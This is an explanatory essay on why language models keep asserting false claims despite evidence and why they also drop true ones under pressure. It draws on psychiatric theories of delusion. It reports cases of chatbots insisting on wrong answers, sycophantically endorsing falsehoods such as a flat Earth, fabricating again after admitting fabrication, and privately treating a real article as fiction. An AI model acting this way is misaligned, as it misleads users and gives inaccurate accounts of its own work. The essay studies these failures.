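# Why language models hold onto false claims after being shown evidence against them

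## What it means for a language model to hold onto a false claim

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes keep asserting a claim after a user, a document or a search result has shown it to be false. Some researchers compare this to delusion, the psychiatric symptom in which a person holds onto a belief despite evidence against it.

An exchange from September 2026 is a clear example of a model holding onto a false claim. A content creator known as Husk posted a video in which he asks ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e occurs in the word "seventeen". The chatbot answered three, but the correct answer is four. As Landymore (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, it then spelled the word aloud and again counted three. Husk objected several times and pointed out that the chatbot had spelled out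 four e's about five times. It replied "Alright" and went silent. When he asked whether that meant it agreed, it said, "No, it's still three."

In the video, the chatbot also wrongly names GPT-6 as the model it runs on. An OpenAI employee told Husk that voice mode ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can hand a question to a stronger model but had not done so in this case. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), GPT-Live-1 listens and speaks at the same time, and keeps the conversation going while a separate model does any searching or longer reasoning in the background. By 10 September, developers could pair GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra in that background role, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). The clip is therefore poor evidence about what the best models of the time could do. Husk asked why a user's objection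 had not triggered the hand-over, and the employee conceded that this was a good point.

### Weights and context

A model's weights and its context determine what it is likely to output. The weights are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. They hold whatever the model learned about spelling, history or manners, and they don't change once training ends. The context is all the text the model can read when it produces its next word, including instructions from the company that runs it, documents, search results, the user's messages, and the model's own earlier replies.

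A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next,

$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n;\ \theta),$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is the context and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The software picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the computation again. (A voice model takes in and puts out sound as well, but the same division holds.) One consequence matters a good deal for what follows: as soon as a model has output "three", the word "three" is part of the input for everything it outputs next.

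A correction adds more tokens $x$ to the context and leaves the weights $\theta$ unchanged. It can change the answer only if training has already produced weights under which a message like "no, count again" makes the right answer more probable. Training often does this, but does not guarantee it for a given claim and a given piece of evidence. When the user opens a new conversation, the correction is gone. Some products store notes from past conversations and paste them into later ones, but this also changes only the context, and altering what the model learned would take further training.

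Google's Gemini 3 gave a well-known demonstration in November 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had access to it a day before its release. The model at first had no internet connection. Its training data ran only through 2024, as Digital Watch noted in *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, and it maintained that the year was 2024. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* adds that it dismissed Karpathy's repeated attempts at proof and suggested that he was trying to mislead it. Its replies changed as soon as it got access to live search. It apologised and said it was suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock", a line quoted in BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*. The search did not change the model's weights, but it added results from a tool to a context that had previously held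 only a user's word. This is one person's anecdote, so we cannot tell from it whether the source of the evidence or the amount of it made the difference.

### Where the false claim comes from

Gemini 3's date of 2024 is an example of a claim learned in training, since nothing in the conversation suggested it. Such a claim tends to come back in every new conversation, however many users have corrected it before.

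Other claims start in the conversation itself. The model makes a mistake, the mistake enters the context, and later replies repeat it. "Seventeen" looks like a case of this. Husk had asked GPT-Live-1 the same question in July, the day the model came out, and Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker*, reports that it answered "two". If training had fixed "three" as a fact about the word, I would expect the model to answer "three" both times. It seems more likely that the model counts letters badly and, in the September clip, stayed with the first number it gave. I would not put much weight on two viral clips, however, because models choose their words with some randomness and OpenAI may have changed the model between July and September.

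A false claim can also come from the prompt, rather than from the model's training or its earlier replies. Suppose a shop's instructions to its chatbot contain last year's returns policy, and a customer pastes in this year's from the shop's website. Both policies are now in the context, and the chatbot has to favour one of them. If it keeps stating the old one, it is holding onto a false claim.

A rough way to tell these cases apart is to change one thing and ask again. If the claim came from the prompt, deleting the suspect instruction should remove it. In a new conversation with the same instructions, a claim that began as the model's own slip in the earlier conversation will often disappear, while one from training will usually return. A claim can also have more than one source. For example, training might leave a model inclined both to undercount letters and to stand by whatever it has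 just output, in which case the weights and the conversation both contribute to "it's still three".

### Persistence, error and giving way

Persistence here means continuing to assert a false claim after adequate evidence against it has entered the context. GPT-Live-1's wrong number in July was an ordinary error, because Dellinger's account mentions no correction before Husk ended the conversation. The September answer was persistence, because the context contained the spelled-out word and anyone can count the e's in it.

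The word "adequate" matters in that definition because a model should sometimes refuse a correction. A model that dropped true claims whenever a user disagreed would be useless, and one that correctly counts four e's in "seventeen" is right to keep that answer when a user insists on five, even if it looks stubborn. The Gemini 3 case is harder to judge. A model with no clock or search cannot independently check the date, and people do try to trick chatbots, so some suspicion of a user who says it is already next year is reasonable. How much proof should have overcome that suspicion is debatable, unlike the number of e's in a word.

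The opposite failure is giving way: abandoning a true claim under pressure that contains no evidence. When a model does this to agree with the user, researchers call it sycophancy. Someone who tests only for persistence could end up praising a model that yields to everybody, and someone who tests only for giving way could praise one that never yields at all, which is why experiments need to measure both. (Sycophancy also figures in a separate line of research on whether chatbots worsen psychosis in the people who use them, which is the concern of *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026). That work is about the delusions of users.)

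Whether a model has revised a false claim depends on the claims it makes after a correction, not on what it says about the correction. *AI Knows What's Wrong But Cannot Fix It* (2026) describes a model that invented vivid details about a person's experiences while helping with biographical writing. After a correction, it accurately admitted that it had fabricated them. It then produced more fabrications, which it presented as "drawing on the emotional truth of the experience". This is a repeated kind of error rather than one claim held throughout, but revision can be measured the same way in both cases.

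A model can also hold onto a false claim without showing it in its answer. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes how Gemini 3 edited a nonfiction article about events in 2025 as requested. But its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers, described the article as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". The edited article showed no disagreement about the year.

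### Delusion in psychiatry

The DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, describes delusion in two ways. Its glossary keeps an older wording, which defines a delusion as a false belief, based on incorrect inference about external reality, that a person firmly holds despite what almost everyone else believes and despite obvious proof to the contrary. This definition excludes beliefs that are ordinary in the person's culture, such as articles of religious faith. The manual's account of psychotic disorders has a shorter description, which omits the word "false" and defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence".

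There is a good reason to drop the requirement that a delusion be false. A man may be convinced that his wife is unfaithful, on no evidence and against all argument, and happen to be right. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists such true delusions among the main objections to the glossary wording, along with the difficulty of defining incontrovertible proof. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the same shift in emphasis over time, from the falseness of the belief to its fixity. This emphasis is convenient for studying language models, because experimenters can choose claims that nobody disputes are false and put all their effort into measuring how the model responds to evidence.

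Writers on the subject return most often to Capgras delusion, in which a patient believes that someone close, usually a spouse or relative, has been replaced by an impostor who looks the same. It is named after the psychiatrist Joseph Capgras, who with Reboul-Lachaux in 1923 described a woman convinced that doubles had replaced her husband, her children and her neighbours (*Capgras delusion for animals and inanimate objects in Parkinson’s Disease*). Zigic and Aljukic (2025), in *Capgras syndrome in an elderly patient with severe organic comorbidities and aggression*, report a case from Bosnia and Herzegovina. An 84-year-old man accused his wife of not being his wife, demanded to see her identity card and threatened to report her to the police. When she locked herself in the bathroom, he broke down the door. The neighbours called the police, who restrained him.

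Such a delusion invites comparison with models partly because it can be so narrow. A patient may report nothing unusual apart from the one belief about the one person, much as a chatbot can hold a fluent conversation and still keep a false claim about a single word. The comparison is also attractive because psychiatry and philosophy already have detailed theories of why a claim survives the evidence against it, and those theories differ in testable ways.

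*Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) borrows the word "delusion" and turns a definition that stresses conviction into a measurement. The researchers average the model's confidence over the questions it answers correctly. They count any wrong answer with confidence above that average as a delusion, and the remaining wrong answers as ordinary hallucinations, the usual term for plausible falsehoods in a model's output. The result depends heavily on how they measure confidence. On a set of trivia questions, 21% of the wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized model, counted as delusions when the researchers calculated confidence from the token probabilities, and 78% did when they had the model state its confidence in words.

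High confidence is also different from persistence, because a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence and still drop it at the first piece of evidence. Xu and colleagues found that high-confidence errors were the ones models tended to reaffirm when prompted to reconsider, which suggests that confidence and persistence go together. But a prompt to reconsider contains no new evidence, so this finding doesn't show persistence in the sense used here.

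The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) notes that definitions of delusion rest on how people behave and leave the underlying mechanism open. This makes it possible to compare a chatbot with a patient who has delusions, but it also means that similar behaviour is no evidence of a similar cause.

A model that holds onto a false claim differs greatly from a person with a delusion. Delusions are symptoms of illness or brain damage, whereas GPT-Live-1 was working as built, and there is no healthy version of it for comparison. Delusions also commonly cause fear and distress and can wreck a person's life. There is no evidence of anything comparable in the models. Gemini 3 used the phrase "temporal shock," but a model trained on human writing could produce that phrase without being in any such state.

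Of the differences between a patient's delusion and a model's false claim, memory is the most likely to mislead. A patient who has heard the same objection from family and doctors for a month usually remembers it and still holds the belief. If a thousand users correct a model's wrong year in separate conversations, each conversation starts without the other corrections, because they did not update the model's weights. Repeating the error across those conversations is therefore not evidence that the model resisted a thousand corrections. Only how a model responds to evidence within one context resembles a delusion's resistance.

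### Two questions

There are two possible explanations for why a model repeats a false claim when the evidence against it is in its context. The first is that the evidence influences the model's output, but too little to outweigh the expectations it learned in training. Similarly, a leading theory of delusion holds that the brain combines expectations with observations, weighting each by its estimated reliability. The second is that the model fails to check what it has already said. On this explanation, GPT-Live-1 produced the letters of "seventeen" and a total, but no step in its computation compared them. Some theorists of delusion likewise propose that patients lack a working capacity to evaluate a belief once they have adopted it. Stronger evidence should help with the first problem but may not help with the second, where a prompt to compare the letters with the total might be enough.

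The other question is whether the persistent claim is a belief at all. Most researchers expect a belief to respond to evidence and to guide action. Delusions by definition respond poorly to evidence, and they vary in how much they guide action. The man in Bosnia broke down a door, but other patients with Capgras say that their wife has been replaced and never look for her. Those who hold the doxastic view count delusions as defective beliefs, while those with a non-doxastic view class them as something else, such as imaginings that the patient mistakes for beliefs.

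Whether a language model holds a view about what it says affects whether its false statements count as dishonest. If GPT-Live-1 had a settled view that there were three e's, its answer was an honest mistake. If its internal computation represented four e's while the voice kept saying three, the case looks closer to deception. If it held no view either way, neither description fits, and a test that sorts a model's statements into honest and dishonest ones would not apply to this answer.

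## When models keep false claims and when they give way

A theory of why models keep false claims despite contrary evidence has to account for how often they do so and under what conditions. It also has to account for why the same models often drop true claims when a user simply disagrees.

### Two error rates

The persistence rate is the share of a model's false claims that it keeps despite valid evidence, and the giving-way rate is the share of its true claims that it drops under pressure without evidence. Both rates would be zero for a model that revised its claims perfectly.

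A test that reports only how often a model changed its answer after a challenge cannot tell the two failures apart. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. A user then challenges every answer, offering valid evidence against the wrong ones and bare disagreement against the right ones. (For simplicity, every wrong answer that changes becomes right, and every right answer that changes becomes wrong.)

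| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected, out of 40 | 36 | 16 |
| Right answers dropped, out of 60 | 6 | 26 |
| Answers changed, out of 100 | 42 | 42 |
| Persistence rate | 10% | 60% |
| Giving-way rate | 10% | 43% |
| Right answers at the end | 90 | 50 |

Each model changed 42 answers. Model A revised well and finished with 90 correct. Model B changed about two in five answers whether or not the user was right, and finished with ten fewer correct answers than it started with.

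Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a formula for when challenges help overall. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right at first, $k$ the share of right answers that the model drops and $c$ the share of wrong answers that it corrects. A round of challenges then changes accuracy by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k,$$

which is positive only when $a < c/(c+k)$. For Model A the threshold is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90%, well above its starting accuracy of 60%. For Model B it is 48%, so the challenges do harm. The formula also implies that the same habits cost more in a model that is usually right, since it has more right answers to lose.

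Whether keeping or changing an answer counts as a failure depends on what the user offered. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) sorts answers by whether they were right at first and whether the model kept them under pressure. It does not count keeping a wrong answer as sycophancy, which is fair because pressure alone is no reason to change.

### Errors that models make with high confidence

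Xu and colleagues, who named high-confidence errors "delusions" in March 2025, also tried to get rid of them by asking models to reconsider, retraining the models and giving them documents.

Models tended to stand by these errors when asked to reconsider, even though they were told to reply "I insist" only if careful reflection turned up nothing to improve. For the retraining, the researchers replaced a model's wrong answers to trivia questions with "I don't know" and trained it on the result. When these refusals made up 10% of the training examples, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, learned to refuse 22% of the questions that had produced high-confidence errors and 44% of those that had produced other errors. When refusals made up 50% of the examples, it refused 73% and 91%. At 90%, the gap nearly closed, but the model refused 93% of all questions, including many it could have answered.

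Giving the models documents worked much better. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the trivia questions rose from 69% to 88% when it had 20 retrieved passages in its context. High-confidence errors fell from 7.3% of all answers to 2.6%, a drop of 65%, while other errors fell by 68%. In Mistral-7B, another small model, high-confidence errors fell by 72% and other errors by 55%. High confidence made errors harder to remove by reflection or retraining, but it did little to stop evidence from correcting them.

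That result is a limited measure of persistence. The model received the passages together with the question, before it had given an answer. The figures also compare only totals before and after, so they do not show which individual errors survived.

The models are now old, and most are small. Nearly all date from 2023 and 2024, and the main ones have between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). Larger size improved accuracy more than it reduced misplaced confidence. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 answered 75% of the trivia questions correctly, compared with 60% for the 7-billion version. But when the researchers calculated confidence from token probabilities, 23% of the larger model's errors counted as delusions, slightly more than the smaller model's 21%.

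To study how such errors form, Xu and colleagues also trained models on questions about invented entities, with wrong answers mixed into the training data. High-confidence errors increased most when the wrong answers to a question agreed with one another. When the wrong answers differed, the models still made mistakes, but with less confidence. This suggests that repeating one falsehood in training is more likely to produce a confident error than including many different ones.

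### Conclusions that outlast their evidence

Strictly speaking, a model can persist in a conclusion only if it has already reached it and is then given a good reason to drop it. *DeltaLogic* (2026) comes close to testing this by editing one premise of a short logic problem and checking whether the model's conclusion changes when it should. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, got 67% of the original problems right but only 47% of the edited ones.

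How well the models revised their conclusions depended on the kind of edit. When an edit added a premise that supported a new conclusion, Qwen3-1.7B revised correctly every time. When an edit removed the support for a conclusion, the larger Qwen3-4B never revised correctly on one of the problem sets, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini did so two-thirds of the time. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, avoided outdated conclusions only by giving no conclusion at all. The Qwen results rest on just 30 problems, and all these models are far smaller than a commercial chatbot. Still, the results suggest that a model may be good at adding conclusions and bad at withdrawing them. Such a model would revise readily in some tests and keep outdated claims in others, a difference that a single persistence rate would miss.

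*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a benchmark in which a model works out a hidden rule or diagnoses a faulty circuit as information accumulates over many turns. The number of possible answers is finite, so a program can check after every turn which ones the evidence still allows. BeliefTrack distinguishes three kinds of failure: abandoning a conclusion that still holds, failing to update one that no longer does, and letting irrelevant material affect a conclusion. Models without special training or prompting failed severely.

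*AGM-Bench* takes its rules from AGM theory, a formal account of rational belief revision named after the logicians Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. One rule, Success, requires the revised beliefs to include the new information. This makes sense when a test stipulates that the new information is true. If the rule were applied to anything a user typed, a model that accepted every claim would get full marks. A model's Success score can therefore show that it holds onto false claims, but detecting that it gives way too easily requires cases in which it should reject what it is told.

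*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoPE-Bench, a benchmark that tests for both failures on the same questions. Each question comes in six versions. In the most demanding version, a passage supports one answer, the user asserts another, and the model originally gave a third. Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model from 2026, adopted the passage's answer 44% of the time and the user's 22.5% of the time. In the remaining third of cases, it kept its original answer or gave another.

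However, the passages in this version are false by design. For some questions, the researchers swapped a name in a genuine passage so that it contradicted the model's correct answer, then scored the model as stubborn if it kept that answer, even though it was correct. CoPE-Bench is therefore a good measure of whether text in the context can override what a model learned in training, but it doesn't measure whether the model gives evidence the weight it deserves.

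### True claims dropped under pressure

Experiments on giving way have tested larger and newer models. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* at the COP31 climate conference. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that in one part of the study, the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement and then with claims of expertise and fabricated evidence. Every model gave way, and some endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

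About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points across the 15 models. Together, these figures suggest that disagreement alone lowered accuracy by some 25 to 28 points, and that claimed expertise and fabricated evidence lowered it by only six or seven more. Fabricated evidence may still be persuasive, since the answers that were easiest to change had already changed by the time the researchers used it.

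The same study suggests that models revise badly in both directions partly because they misjudge evidence. When the researchers asked whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim, even the best systems were right only 71% to 77% of the time, as Global Issues notes. A model that makes this mistake will sometimes make the wrong revision, even if it readily changes its answers.

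Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, also found that many answers change early. They asked six models 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medicine and hate speech, then argued for the wrong answer over several turns. After each message they asked the question again separately and read the answer from the token probabilities, so a reply that merely sounded firm did not count as resistance. In Llama 3.2-3B, the smallest model, 82.5% of the changes came at the first persuasive turn.

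The researchers scored robustness as 100 minus the percentage of questions on which a model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one by the fourth turn. With the basic messages, Llama 3.2-3B averaged 3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, the most robust of the six models, averaged 72. The models did worst on medical questions, with an average of 18 across all six. Even GPT-4o-mini scored only 43 on them, compared with 84 on general knowledge.

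GPT-4o wrote the persuasive messages, which included logical arguments and, in one version, invented statistics. Someone who couldn't check such a message might reasonably take it seriously, so a model that changes its answer in response has accepted bad evidence, which is more forgivable than yielding to "I disagree". Further training on persuasion attempts raised GPT-4o-mini's robustness score to 98.6, but the score counts only the right answers that a model gives up. A high score could therefore mean that the model has become better at judging arguments or that it has learned to ignore them.

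In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of five claims that most people would treat as settled: the Earth is round, the Moon landings happened, evolution is true, Madrid is the capital of Spain, and 2 + 2 = 4. Their prompts contained no evidence about the claims. Some appealed to friendship and trust. Others argued that a model cannot really know anything, turned its earlier concessions against it, or criticised the way it was arguing.

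The first cohort had eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Appeals to trust were enough to make all eight give way, typically within three to eight turns. One DeepSeek model replied that the Earth is flat after being urged to stop hiding behind its training data. The second cohort, tested in February 2026, had eight successors, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Some of these resisted the appeals to trust and explained why they rejected the user's premises, but they gave way to a longer argument. The researchers first got a model to concede that it could not verify its own training, then argued that it therefore had no grounds for rejecting any particular claim, including the false one.

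These results show that a model can be talked out of a claim, but not how often this happens, because the researchers ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way if it did so even once. They also counted it as giving way whether it endorsed the falsehood or only suspended judgement. The published results do not separate these two outcomes, although a model that says it can't be certain of anything after a long sceptical argument has made a much smaller mistake than one that says the Earth is flat.

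In the study by Sokol and colleagues, models kept a claim while they could rebut the objections to it and withdrew it when they ran out of rebuttals. The researchers expected someone who firmly held a belief to respond differently. A person faced with a clever argument that 2 + 2 = 5 can admit to having no answer and still conclude that the argument must be wrong somewhere. No model did this. The researchers did not test people with the same script, so the contrast with humans is a prediction.

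More recent models vary widely in how easily they give way. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tests models as tutors in statics, the branch of engineering that calculates the forces in structures such as bridges and roof trusses. In one part of the test, a model receives a student's correct solution with a message from the student saying it is wrong. On problems they had already solved, proprietary models rejected the correct solution 12.4% of the time. The rate was 1.6% for Gemini 4 Argon and 25.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, this part contains only correct work, so a tutor that approved everything would pass it.

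### What predicts whether a claim survives

**Confidence** is the best-supported predictor of whether a model keeps a claim. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes a minimum standard: a model should not defer more often when its confidence is high than when it is low. Models seem to meet this standard on average. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models switch more readily when their first answer was wrong, and attributed this to lower confidence.

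Lee measured the effect of confidence directly by giving multiple-choice questions to four open models with up to 8 billion parameters. After every answer, the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In random pairs of one right answer that a model kept and one that it dropped, the model had initially been more confident in the kept answer 72% to 80% of the time, depending on the model and the length of reply allowed. Qwen3-4B still dropped 11% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence.

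**Room to reason** affects how often a model corrects its errors. Lee ran the same challenge with replies limited to 96 tokens and again with a limit of 1,024. On a standard set of exam questions, Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers under the short limit and 43% under the long one. The share of right answers it dropped rose much less, from 8% to 14%. After the challenge, overall accuracy fell by 1.3 points with short replies, which could be noise, and rose by 5.7 points with long ones. The challenge contained no evidence, so the improvement must have come from the model working through the question again. A test that cuts replies short could therefore greatly overstate how often a model keeps its wrong answers.

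**Model size** does not reliably predict robustness. The smallest model in the persuasion study was the least robust, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 averaged 49 out of 100 with the basic messages, while the 72-billion version averaged 33 and the similarly sized Llama 3.3-70B averaged 22. Differences in training probably explain much of this variation, although the study did not isolate them.

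The content of a challenge affects how models respond, even when its conclusion is false. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) added a wrong answer and a justification for it to each problem in a set. The most persuasive justifications were plausible ones that another model had produced while getting the problem wrong. These reduced average performance by 34%, compared with 11% and 7% for two other kinds of justification.

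**The source of a correction** has no consistent effect. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* found that models switched answers more often when the prompt invoked an authority, whether their first answer was right or wrong. In Huang and colleagues' persuasion study, attributing the message to a supervisor lowered Llama 3.3-70B's robustness on general knowledge from 45 to 32 but raised Mistral 7B's from 9 to 27.

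CoPE-Bench compares the influence of a document with that of a user, and the document influenced Qwen3.5-9B more. But He and colleagues always put the document before the question and the user's claim after it, so the source and position of the text changed together, and the effect of order remains an open question. Sokol and colleagues also used only one sequence of challenges, and they note that a different sequence might produce different results. In an ordinary conversation, the model's own earlier answer comes before the correction, which may also affect the outcome.

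### One system, both failures

The same model can cling to its claims in some cases and give way in others. On the same set of CoPE-Bench questions, Qwen3.5-9B sometimes failed to adopt the answer in a passage and sometimes adopted a user's unsupported answer. Large models showed a similar mixture on Belief-R, a 2024 benchmark, where they scored close to chance. According to Sokol and colleagues' summary of the results, the models sometimes changed answers too readily and at other times refused updates that the evidence called for. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) draws a related lesson from Belief-R, that models open to genuine evidence also risk dropping sound conclusions.

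Perhaps each model has a general tendency to change its answer, which is too weak for some claims and too strong for others. Lee found some support for this idea by steering Qwen3-4B, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activations while it ran. At one setting, the rate at which the model dropped right answers fell from 6.1% to zero, but the rate at which it corrected wrong ones also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. The model had to answer immediately, without reasoning first.

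A general readiness to change answers explains the results much less well when a model has room to reason. On a set of school science questions, raising the token limit from 96 to 1,024 increased the share of wrong answers that Qwen3-4B corrected from 21% to 50%. The share of right answers that it dropped stayed at 3.6%, although a greater general readiness to change should have raised both shares.

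An explanation of why models keep false claims must also account for why they abandon correct ones. If models give too much weight to what they learned in training, that could explain why a false claim survives a page of evidence, but it is then hard to explain why a right answer given with 90% confidence can disappear after one sentence of doubt. Giving too much weight to whatever the user has just written could explain the second failure, but not easily the first. An adequate explanation has to identify what determines whether a model keeps a particular claim in a particular conversation.

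## The predictive-processing theory of delusion

Delusions pose much the same puzzle as the false claims that language models hold onto. The predictive-processing theory tries to explain why patients often adopt a delusion on very little evidence and then keep it despite a great deal of evidence against it.

### Precision

The theory applies predictive processing, a general account of how the brain works, to psychosis. On this account, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and revises its model of the world to reduce prediction errors, which are mismatches between prediction and input. Sterzer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis*, trace the idea to the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who described perception as unconscious inference.

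Not every error should have the same effect. A strange shape in thick fog is weaker evidence than the same shape in daylight. The theory captures this difference with precision, the reliability that the brain assigns to an expectation or an observation (formally, the inverse of its variance). If both follow bell curves, the best combined estimate is

$$\mu_{\text{post}} = \frac{\pi_0\mu_0 + \pi_e x}{\pi_0 + \pi_e} = \mu_0 + \frac{\pi_e}{\pi_0 + \pi_e}\,(x - \mu_0),$$

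where $\mu_0$ is the expected value, $x$ is the observed value, and $\pi_0$ and $\pi_e$ are the precisions of the expectation and the evidence. The right-hand form shows the role of the prediction error, $x - \mu_0$. The new estimate is the old one plus a fraction of the error, and the two precisions fix the size of that fraction.

Suppose a walker expects a temperature of 0 degrees and a thermometer reads 10. If the expectation has a precision of 4 and the reading has a precision of 1, the walker's new estimate is 2 degrees. If the precisions are swapped, the estimate is 8 degrees. The estimate changes only because the walker now trusts the reading more than the expectation.

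A strong expectation slows revision without preventing it. If the walker starts with the precise expectation and takes $n$ independent readings of 10 degrees, each with a precision of 1, the estimate is $10n/(4+n)$ degrees, which is 5 after four readings and 8 after sixteen. So a strong prior alone can't explain a belief that survives any amount of evidence, at least if the precisions stay fixed and the evidence keeps coming.

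In this theory, the brain runs this process at many levels at once. Low levels deal with features like edges and sounds, and high levels deal with abstract matters such as another person's intentions. Each level sends predictions to the one below and receives prediction errors from it.

### How a delusion forms

On the standard version of the theory, psychosis begins when the brain assigns too little precision to its expectations, too much to its senses, or both. Small coincidences then produce large prediction errors that seem to need an explanation. This fits the uneasy period that often precedes a first psychotic episode, when patients feel that ordinary events carry hidden meaning. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* (Bortolotti and Miyazono, 2015) gives the example of someone who becomes absorbed by the pattern of colours on the doors of a street. The idea that an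 unknown organisation is using the doors to send a secret message would explain why the pattern seems so important.

The theory also covers patients who feel that an outside force controls their movements. People normally predict the sensations their own actions will cause, so those sensations don't surprise them. If the prediction is too weak, the sensations surprise the patient, who may infer that somebody else caused the movement.

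Sterzer and colleagues review several findings that fit weak expectations. For example, people with psychosis tend to be less susceptible to some visual illusions, which work only because the viewer expects the world to look a certain way. The likely chemical causes include underactive NMDA receptors, which help carry predictions between brain areas, and excess dopamine activity, which may inflate the precision of sensory signals.

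### The brain-imaging evidence

Bortolotti and Miyazono describe an influential experiment behind the theory, a 2007 study by the neuroscientist Philip Corlett and colleagues. Healthy volunteers and people with delusions due to schizophrenia learned to predict which foods would cause an allergic reaction, while a scanner recorded activity in the right prefrontal cortex, a region that earlier studies had linked to prediction errors. In the healthy volunteers, this region responded much more strongly when an outcome contradicted their prediction than when it confirmed it. The difference was smaller in the patients, as though even outcomes they had predicted somewhat surprised them.

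*Understanding delusions* also reports that among patients in a first episode of psychosis, those with a more abnormal signal had more severe delusions. Corlett and Fletcher (2012), in *The neurobiology of schizotypy*, found a related correlation in healthy people who reported odd experiences and beliefs. Medication or long illness is therefore less likely to have produced the whole effect, but a correlation can't show that the abnormal signal causes the beliefs. The experiment also used associations that people had only just learned, so it is better evidence about how delusions form than about why an old one survives argument.

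Griffiths and colleagues re-examined the behavioural side of these studies in *Delusions and prediction error* (2014). They concluded that inconsistent methods significantly weakened the studies' claims, although the data remained compatible with the theory. In a reply with the same main title, Corlett and Fletcher (2015) defended the experiments and pointed out that the critics had not found a fundamental problem with the model. The more recent *Different learning aberrations relate to delusion-like beliefs with different contents* suggests that delusions may arise from several faults in learning rather than one.

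### Why an easily formed belief is hard to shift

The equation has trouble explaining why a delusion lasts after it forms. A patient who adopts a delusion must let observations outweigh expectations, like the walker who jumps to 8 degrees. To keep the delusion, the patient must then let expectations outweigh observations, like the walker who barely moves from 0. Bortolotti and Miyazono note that in some versions of the theory prediction errors have too much precision, which would explain why delusions form, while in others they have too little, which would explain why delusions last.

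Theorists have paid much more attention to how delusions form than to why they persist. *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance* (Lincoln, Romberg and colleagues, 2026) found 74 published models that address why delusions persist, but only two were specifically about persistence.

The two imbalances could both be present if they occur at different levels of the brain's hierarchy. A patient might have weak expectations about sights and sounds but very strong abstract beliefs, perhaps because the brain relies on them to make up for unreliable perception. Someone who strongly believes in a plot would then see an ambiguous glance as hostile and take it as confirmation of the plot.

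Some evidence supports this. Sterzer and colleagues cite a study in which people prone to delusions relied less on prior beliefs when making perceptual judgements, but not when making cognitive ones. Hallucinations fit the theory less well. People who hear voices are more susceptible to hallucinations that experimenters induce by conditioning, which suggests that their perceptual expectations are unusually strong. The theory would therefore seem to require a patient with both symptoms to have weak and strong expectations at the same time.

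Expectations might also be weak at first and gain precision as the illness goes on, since delusions are often still malleable in early psychosis and become fixed in chronic patients. One suggested reason is that a brain whose predictions keep failing eventually treats new evidence as noise and learns less from it. Harding, Wolpe and colleagues (2024), in *A new predictive coding model for a more comprehensive account of delusions*, object that this doesn't explain the crucial moment when a patient desperate for an explanation finds one, sometimes in an instant, that hardly anything can dislodge afterward.

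Behaviour can also help to maintain a belief. Many of the models that Lincoln and colleagues reviewed include a role for avoidance. A patient who stays away from a supposed danger never has the experience that would show it to be harmless. The belief then survives partly because the patient never encounters the evidence against it, which differs from keeping a belief after seeing such evidence.

**Memory.** A more ambitious reply is that the same fault that creates the delusion also makes it persist. Recalling a memory makes it temporarily open to change before the brain stores it again, a process known as reconsolidation. Ordinarily, if a cue keeps appearing without the outcome it used to predict, a person learns that the connection no longer holds. Corlett and colleagues proposed that in psychosis, stray prediction errors keep bringing the delusion to mind without disproving it, and that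 each reminder strengthens the belief.

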